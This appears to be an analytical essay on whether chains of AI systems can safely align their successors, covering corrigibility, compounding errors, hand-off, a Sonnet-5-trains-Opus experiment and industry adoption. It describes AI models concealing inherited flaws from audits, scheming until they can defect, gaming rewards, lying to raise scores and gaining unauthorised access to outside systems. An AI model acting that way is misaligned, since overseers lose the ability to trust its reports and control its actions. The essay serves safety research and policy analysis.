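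The argument depends on why a system accepts correction. A system might cooperate because doing so serves its own long-term values, which are very close to its overseer's. *Corrigibility* warns that a slight difference in values could turn the two into adversaries. The system Christiano wants instead switches off because its overseer would prefer that. He thinks this kind of corrigibility needs only a rough model of what people want, since it is easy to predict that they don't want to be lied to, and he expects more intelligent systems to predict this better.

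In the same essay, Christiano discusses Yudkowsky's worry that a system could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so the system would not treat it as a rule to look up and reinterpret. This disagreement is unresolved, and it concerns the step at which people would be least able to check who was right.

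Christiano also admits that the ravine is a simplification. Some small changes would still make a system fall, and corrigibility learned in training may fail in situations unlike those the system trained on. A successor will meet many such situations, because it can do things its predecessor couldn't.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the ravine as an abstract description of ordinary engineering. Engineers test a design, work out what is wrong and fix it. They need the system to be corrigible because otherwise it generally has an incentive to interfere. In this view, the engineers do much of the correcting, so errors keep shrinking only while they understand the systems well enough to find the faults.

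A more recent reason to expect that errors won't accumulate is that models first learn from vast amounts of human text, as Transformer explains. Garriga-Alonso says this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values. A successor that learns from the same text therefore need not inherit its predecessor's misunderstandings. Partly because of this kind of progress, some researchers have become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

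But a system can understand human values without acting on them. The protection also weakens as AI systems design more of their successors' training, because a predecessor's mistakes can then reach its successor through the examples it writes and the behaviour it rewards.

### Why errors might grow

Each system will probably be harder for people to understand than the one before it. In October 2026 Christiano predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). Developers would then have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that AI's ability to obscure what it is doing makes this harder.

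Relying on AI reviewers creates a problem that better reviewing can't fix. If one system helps train its successor and also produces the evidence that the successor is safe, a hidden flaw in the first system can affect both the training and the evidence.

Here is an illustration. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the current system has a hidden flaw, which it would pass on to its successor and conceal in the audit. If the current system is sound, there is a 10 per cent chance that it produces a flawed successor anyway, and its audit catches nine in ten of those. The chance that a flawed successor gets through is

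(0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.06

Making the sound system's audit perfect lowers this only to 0.05. An outside audit that caught half of the inherited flaws would lower it to about 0.035, even if it caught nothing else. So a mediocre independent check can be worth more than an excellent check that depends on the current system. A different company's model could provide an independent check, though models from different companies share some mistakes.

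A scheming system might also behave perfectly until the step that matters most. A commenter on Clymer's 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines a system that plans to do six-month research tasks safely, then defect when people let it create its successor. Its record on the research tasks would give no warning. The commenter suggests that people might be able to detect the intention itself, and considers this more tractable than making AI behave well in wholly unfamiliar conditions. The commenter also proposes using varied AI researchers that are likely to go wrong in different ways, so that each can notice and repair the others' faults. This could reduce errors, as long as the researchers don't share the same faults.

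Passing on a hidden aim isn't easy either. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that misaligned AI systems would also have to worry that their successors won't be aligned to them. This may make some of them reluctant to build a successor at all. But a successor that fails to inherit the hidden aim is still unlikely to have the aims its developers wanted.

The risk of error may also jump at a single step in the chain. In an interview that Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving says he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If nine steps each carry a 1 per cent risk and the one that crosses human level carries a 20 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all ten is about 73 per cent, and most of the risk comes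 from that one step. Experience with the earlier steps would reveal little about it.

Chen and colleagues, whose agents fixed ten known faults in small models, warn of a "slowing pace of recursive self-alignment". Faults that show up only after days of work leave time for far fewer attempts to fix them. The researchers expect alignment to keep improving, but possibly more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If alignment does improve more slowly, each new system will be further ahead of the methods for making it safe, and the chance of error will rise.

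### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

Chen and colleagues tried one link of such a chain in an August 2026 study. In most of their experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones, but in an additional experiment they had a released model align a slightly more capable one.

The trainer was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. It trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. This early version had received some initial training with material relevant to alignment, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives a model before release.

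Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults together, because fixing one can make another worse. It could write training data but not invent new training methods. The automated audit Petri scored each attempt. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, made the model better at noticing tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests.

Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65 per cent on the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, whereas Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

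This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, quickly and with little data. But the capability gap was tiny. Opus 4.8 was probably no harder for Sonnet 5 to understand than Sonnet 5 itself, so the experiment hardly tested the worry that successors become incomprehensible. OpenAI's Superalignment team tried a far larger gap in 2023, when it used GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman models. MIT Technology Review's *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to* (2023) described the result as possibly a small step but no big breakthrough. Three years later, according to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, Christiano still counted using weaker models to supervise stronger ones among the methods that nobody had yet shown to work.

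Sonnet 5 kept whatever raised the Petri audit score, and the 65 per cent is also a Petri score, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit. In the main experiments, the researchers kept Petri out of the search and used it only afterwards. The best of more than 50 noisy results will also usually be partly lucky. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a model meant to do research would need.

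The experiment did not cover everything a successor has to keep, either. The ten faults include deception and concealing uncertainty, which bear on accurate reporting, but none concerns skill at alignment research. People also chose the faults, built the audit and set the rules for rejecting an attempt. To learn whether errors shrink or grow, researchers would have to let the newly trained model align a third one, continue the chain for several steps, and measure every model with tests that none of them had used in training. They could also give the first trainer a hidden flaw and see how far down the chain it is passed.

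### When people could stop checking

Hand-off, the point at which people stop playing a meaningful part in checking the research, could come at any step in the chain. The best time depends on whether errors are growing or shrinking from one step to the next.

Suppose people catch and repair 80 per cent of failures in the first three steps and then stop checking. If the error rate starts at 5 per cent and halves at each step, their work raises the chain's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.97, because most of the danger was in the early steps, which people also understand best. If the error rate starts at 1 per cent and doubles at each step, the same work raises the chance of success over five steps only from 0.72 to 0.76. Also checking the last two steps equally well would raise it to 0.94, but people are least likely to catch failures in those steps.

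Handing over early is therefore reasonable if errors shrink quickly along the chain, but reckless if they grow. Early successes barely help developers tell which kind of chain they have. The chance that three steps in a row go well is 0.91 on the halving chain and 0.93 on the doubling one, so three successes are no evidence that handing over is safe. Developers need to measure the error rate at each step more directly, for example by planting flaws in trial successors and counting how many the current system and its human overseers miss.

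Planted flaws would also show whether the human checks still work. If people find none of the flaws they were meant to find, a developer would lose little by ending that kind of checking. That failure would be a reason to stop building more capable systems until the checks improve, though a developer could easily mistake it for a reason to hand over to the AI.

People can hand over some kinds of control before others. *Types of Handoff to AIs* separates handing over decisions from handing over trust. It compares the first to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war has to study the vizier's mind. In principle, AI systems could make all the important decisions while people and other AI systems monitored them too closely for them to take over. Handing over trust means giving up the protection of that monitoring.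 The essay describes this protection as hard to imagine lasting once AI makes every decision, and so argues that handing over decisions will usually involve handing over trust.

This suggests letting AI systems in the chain choose experiments and design training long before they are allowed to approve their own successors. A mistaken choice of experiment wastes some time, but a mistaken approval gives a flawed system control over the evidence about the next one.

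Developers may not be able to wait for good evidence, though. Redwood Research's essay on deference argues that as AI systems become more capable, refusing to defer to them becomes less competitive, and that beyond some level of capability people can no longer control a hostile system. A comment under *Types of handoff to AIs* concludes that it may be right to hand over trust even when there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives are worse.

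### Hoping that AI finds the solution on the way

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Speaking for himself that November, he described how much the plan now relies on later systems in the chain. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, with each improvement producing better AI researchers that make further improvements, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

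In *Paul Christiano*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2026) summarises his guest's view of the alignment plan. Better grading should help for the next few generations of models, as should fixes for the ways that models get high scores without doing what people wanted. But no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

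Several approaches can together have better than even odds of success even if each has less than even odds. For example, if three independent approaches each have a 0.4 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.78. But many current approaches depend on people being able to tell an honest system from one that is good at seeming honest. If all three depend on this, they may fail together, and the chance that at least one works could be close to 0.4.

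The speed of an intelligence explosion makes the chain harder to manage. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says the world could get ten years of AI progress in one. Suppose people need two months to assess each new system. By the time they finished, its successor would be about two months of progress ahead at the present pace, but 20 months ahead at ten times that pace. Developers would have to take bigger steps, check each step less, or hold the next system back while they checked. Christiano thinks it quite likely that at some point during a rapid explosion, people would become unable to control the systems they were producing.

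He had made a related point when he joined the board. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports his view that an intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and failure more harmful. Both the difficulty and the harm would increase along the chain just as people handed over more of the work.

His estimates of the danger have also risen. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4 per cent. In November he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. In his Hinton Lectures the same month, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion.

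These views are compatible with the optimism of *Corrigibility*, because the 2017 argument is about what happens to a chain that starts with a corrigible system, while Christiano's recent concern is how developers make the first one. Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures summarises the evidence that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A system that cares about its score has no particular reason to want a successor that cares about what its overseer wants, and the 2017 argument doesn't show that a chain starting with such a system would become corrigible.

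Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. A backup that didn't depend on those methods would be especially valuable because it could still work if they all failed together. But he told BetaKit and other reporters that the centre's chance of success is closer to 10 per cent than 50.

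## Getting the solution finished in time and used by every developer

The plan can still fail even if the first system is trustworthy, its research is sound, and its successors remain as trustworthy. Somebody might build a dangerous system before the research is finished, or some developer might not use the results even if they arrive in time.

### Human checking sets the pace

By Amdahl's law, if AI instantly does 90 per cent of a research programme that would take people ten years, the programme still takes one year, however many AI systems there are, because people have to do the rest. In the 2023 podcast on Superalignment, Leike described automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. For even one thousand years of work to be finished in a week, people could do at most one week of it themselves, or about one part in 52,000.

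Much of what people keep is checking. Amdahl's law treats their share as fixed, but the time they spend checking grows with the amount there is to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review of the code had become a new bottleneck. (Lines of code overstate the real gain, as Anthropic admits.)

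The company had the same trouble with vetting training environments, which is closer to alignment work. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, attempting tasks in simulated environments for rewards, and faulty environments can teach them to cheat. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each one that the automated monitors flagged, which slowed the process, and some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms.

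A developer could hire more checkers, and ten times as many people would finish a year of checking in about five weeks if the work divided neatly. But few people are expert enough to check alignment research, and the work of combining their results into one safety assessment is hard to divide.

A developer could also let AI do more of the checking. When Anthropic reviewed past failures of its claude.ai service, it found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Such a reviewer is valuable alongside human review, but it would miss too much to replace it well. Handing all the checking to AI would remove the delay, but people would then have to trust the AI reviewers as much as they trust the researchers.

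Automating the engineering would help a great deal even with people setting the pace, as Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved*. Whether it would help enough depends on how fast everything else is moving.

### The race with capabilities research

AI systems that speed up alignment research can also speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. Let *A* be the number of years that alignment research still needs at today's pace, and *C* the number of years, at today's pace, before somebody can build a system that is too dangerous without it. If automation makes the two kinds of research *a* and *c* times as fast, the solution arrives in time only if

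*A* / *a* < *C* / *c*

The table supposes that *A* is ten years and *C* is five. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Alignment research finishes | Dangerous system becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10 years | 5 years |
| Both ten times as fast | 12 months | 6 months |
| Alignment ten times as fast, capabilities four times | 12 months | 15 months |
| Alignment ten times as fast, capabilities fifty times | 12 months | About 1 month |
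| Both ten times as fast, with a nine-month pause in capabilities research | 12 months | 15 months |

Automation helps alignment research finish first only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change which finishes first, and it leaves governments less time to react, so a tenfold speed-up of both could make matters worse.

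There is a good argument that it will do the opposite. Capabilities researchers can usually measure success by a benchmark, the cost of a training run or, in the end, how much customers pay. Alignment researchers often have to rely on human judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes left in automated research will mostly be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. So people can withdraw from capabilities research sooner than from alignment research. If people still do 2 per cent of the work in capabilities and 10 per cent in alignment, Amdahl's law caps the speed-ups at fiftyfold and tenfold (fourth row of the table).

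One of Anthropic's regular tests shows how fast AI can improve at research with a clear score. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to get a speed-up of 4 times.

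Anthropic's figures for research judgement are less impressive. The company took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course and asked models what they would do next. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. At another 127 moments, where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. These sessions dealt with problems such as crashing training runs, so capabilities research still needs human judgement too.

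Some alignment research also has clear scores, and Anthropic's agents did very well on it, so the comparison isn't simply between alignment and capabilities. Such research can be cheap, too. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Their training runs were also small, whereas testing an idea for making a model more capable can require a far larger run. If a shortage of computing power limits research, it might therefore slow capabilities research more than alignment research, as in the third row of the table.

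This advantage may not last. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could come to improve more slowly than capability because the harder failures take days to appear. Their agents each tried about 30 methods in two days. If every trial took two days, each agent would need about two months to try that many. Running more agents could shorten that, but it would use more of the computing power that capabilities researchers also want.

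The researchers suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising of the expensive experiments. They also suggest looking for quick tests that reliably predict the results of slow ones. Both ideas would make alignment research more like capabilities research by giving it faster feedback, but they need enough slow experiments to learn from.

Carlsmith considers it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He still wants to automate alignment research, because human researchers alone would have even less chance of keeping up, but he thinks holding back capabilities remains extremely important. The last row of the table shows how automation makes a pause more useful. Once automated researchers work ten times as fast as people do now, each month of pause gives them time for ten months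 of work at today's pace, provided they keep working during the pause and have enough computing power.

### Will companies give alignment their best systems?

Dickens doubts that they will. His argument starts from how companies use the people they employ:

1. AI companies already have many human-level researchers, namely humans, and assign only a small share of them to alignment.
2. If it made sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it would also make sense to put most of the human researchers on it.
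3. Companies don't do that, so they will probably divide their AI systems much as they divide their people.
4. Capabilities will therefore probably advance faster than safety.

He expects competition to keep the division as it is. When one company builds a human-level AI, the next may be only a few months behind, so the leader will again say it can't risk stopping.

Step 2 is the weak point. A company might reasonably think that today's systems aren't dangerous enough to justify moving most of its staff, but that human-level systems will be. Dickens considers this and says he would find it easier to believe if the companies were already behaving less recklessly.

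Another reply is that the share of resources spent on alignment need not rise. If a company keeps spending 5 per cent, that share will produce much more research later, because each automated researcher will be much more productive. But the same productivity will also speed up the work done with the other 95 per cent. If the two kinds of research speed up equally, a constant share is enough only if alignment was going to finish first anyway.

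Companies' actions in 2026 provide some evidence about step 3. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew a commitment in February to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules.

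Yet Anthropic later slowed itself down several times. By its own account, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in the same month, after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and restored those only after fixing them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. In the summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause.

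OpenAI was the first. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company says that after the attack on Hugging Face it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. That run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, but wrote that later models would require "a willingness to slow down" when protections are insufficient.

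OpenAI says its steps were very costly and delayed its frontier research, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Companies therefore do sometimes give up speed for safety. They also don't act only in response to public embarrassment, since Anthropic took its April measures before the summer's incidents.

But the record contains much less evidence about Dickens's actual prediction, which concerns how companies divide their resources. Most of the effort went into security, monitoring and repairing training environments. This work is useful, and the repairs remove one cause of misalignment, but none of it solves the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The nearest thing to evidence on his prediction is that OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved its research to more secure systems. Neither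 company's account of its pause gives the share of its strongest models' working time spent on alignment research. A developer that relies on automated alignment research could publish that figure every quarter, along with the share spent on capabilities.

The pauses were also short compared with the delay that might be needed. In the illustration where both kinds of research run ten times as fast, alignment research finishes six months too late, so a two-week pause would close a thirteenth of the gap.

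Both the companies and Dickens blame competition. Anthropic said in June that slowing down would probably be good if it gave people more time, but could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By the end of August it was calling for a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the whole industry's pace "as soon as possible", and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for greater coordination. In a later assessment of its summer incidents, it said it was critical for alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities advance.

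A commitment that depends on rivals joining has no effect until they do. These statements therefore support Dickens's point that a company can sincerely believe alignment should come first and still carry on because it expects its rivals to. But they also count against him, since a company that expected to put capabilities first regardless would have little reason to ask for rules that stop everybody, unless it thought the rules would protect its lead.

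### One developer can find the method, but others have to use it

If any developer finds a method that aligns superintelligence and publishes it, the others can copy it, so discovery can be best-shot across the whole industry. If six developers search independently and each has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74.

If one developer's dangerous system can harm everybody, safety requires every developer to use the method. Suppose that each of the six has a 0.95 chance of adopting it once it is published, again independently. The chance that they all do is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, which is also roughly the chance that at least one of them finds the method when each has a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that somebody finds the method and everybody adopts it is about 0.54.

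| Number of developers (illustrative) | Each adopts with chance 0.90 | Each adopts with chance 0.95 | Each adopts with chance 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

Each new developer makes it more likely that someone will find a solution, but less likely that every developer will use it. The figures in the table also cover only one decision per developer, whereas developers would have to use the method on every powerful model they build.

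Because developers can shirk, Hirshleifer's conclusions about voluntary giving apply here, though they did not apply to research problems. A developer that adopts a safety method bears the burden itself but shares the benefit with everyone. Monitoring on OpenAI's scale is expensive, and safeguards can annoy customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A struggling company could be tempted to do without both the monitoring and the safeguards.

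A developer can also fail to apply a method it fully supports. Anthropic works hard to avoid training models on their chain of thought, but found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. The break-ins it reported in July happened in the testing environment of an outside company, which had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of security practices. So outside testers, as well as developers, have to get things right.

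A method discovered by one developer helps the others only if it also works on their models. At least one method that Anthropic's agents found on small models had no measurable benefit for a large one. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents in its later study, so that other developers can search for methods suited to their own models. That may be more useful than publishing a single fix, though each developer then has to run the search and check the results competently.

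### Protecting everyone from a developer that doesn't adopt

Brooks's objection to Anarchia applies here too. Just as an islander can wall off a neighbour who won't build, the world may be able to protect itself from a developer that ignores the solution. Let *d* be the chance that one or more developers failing to adopt does no catastrophic harm, either because something stops their systems or because the systems turn out to be harmless. Then

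*P*(no catastrophe) = *P*(all adopt) + *P*(not all adopt) × *d*

With six developers at 0.95 each, this is 0.74 if *d* is zero, 0.87 if *d* is 0.5 and 0.95 if *d* is 0.8. Adoption is strictly a weakest-link problem only if *d* is zero.

A safe leading system could raise *d* by defending everyone else. It might find and repair weaknesses in important software, watch for attacks by other AI systems, or help governments respond. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. For this to work, the safe system must arrive early enough to put the defences in place before a misaligned system appears. It must also be possible to defend against a misaligned system without being vastly more capable than it is, and nobody knows whether that is true.

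Weaknesses also have to be fixed once they are found. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the bottleneck became fixing them fast enough. Amdahl's law applies here too, because overall progress is limited by how quickly each organisation installs the repairs. If a rival is only a few months behind, many repairs may come too late. If defence means shutting down a rival's system, a government would have to do it, perhaps in another country, because a company has no authority to.

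Sharing a method helps by making developers more likely to adopt it. If the method is cheap and easy enough to raise each of the six developers' chance of adopting it from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance that all six do rises from 0.74 to 0.94. The method has to suit different models, be cheap, barely reduce performance, and come with tests of whether a developer has applied it properly. The discoverer must also be willing to give it away, even if it has commercial value or reveals how to build more capable systems. Sharing won't persuade a developer that doesn't believe there is a danger to adopt the method.

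Regulation could bind that developer as well. It could also give the research more time, which a leading company can't easily do alone. If a company is six months ahead and pauses for nine, it will be three months behind when it resumes, assuming its rivals carry on at the same pace, and will have lost the lead it needed to protect anyone. Anthropic similarly says that a pause by one company would mainly change who the front-runner is.

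In Anthropic's account, a pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Governments have solved similar problems before, as with the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the inspections and the trust took decades.

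A binding rule would also make the developers' choices depend on one another. If one well-enforced rule had a 0.95 chance of making all six comply, the chance of full adoption would be 0.95 instead of 0.74. But if regulators required a method that didn't work, all six could comply and still be unsafe.
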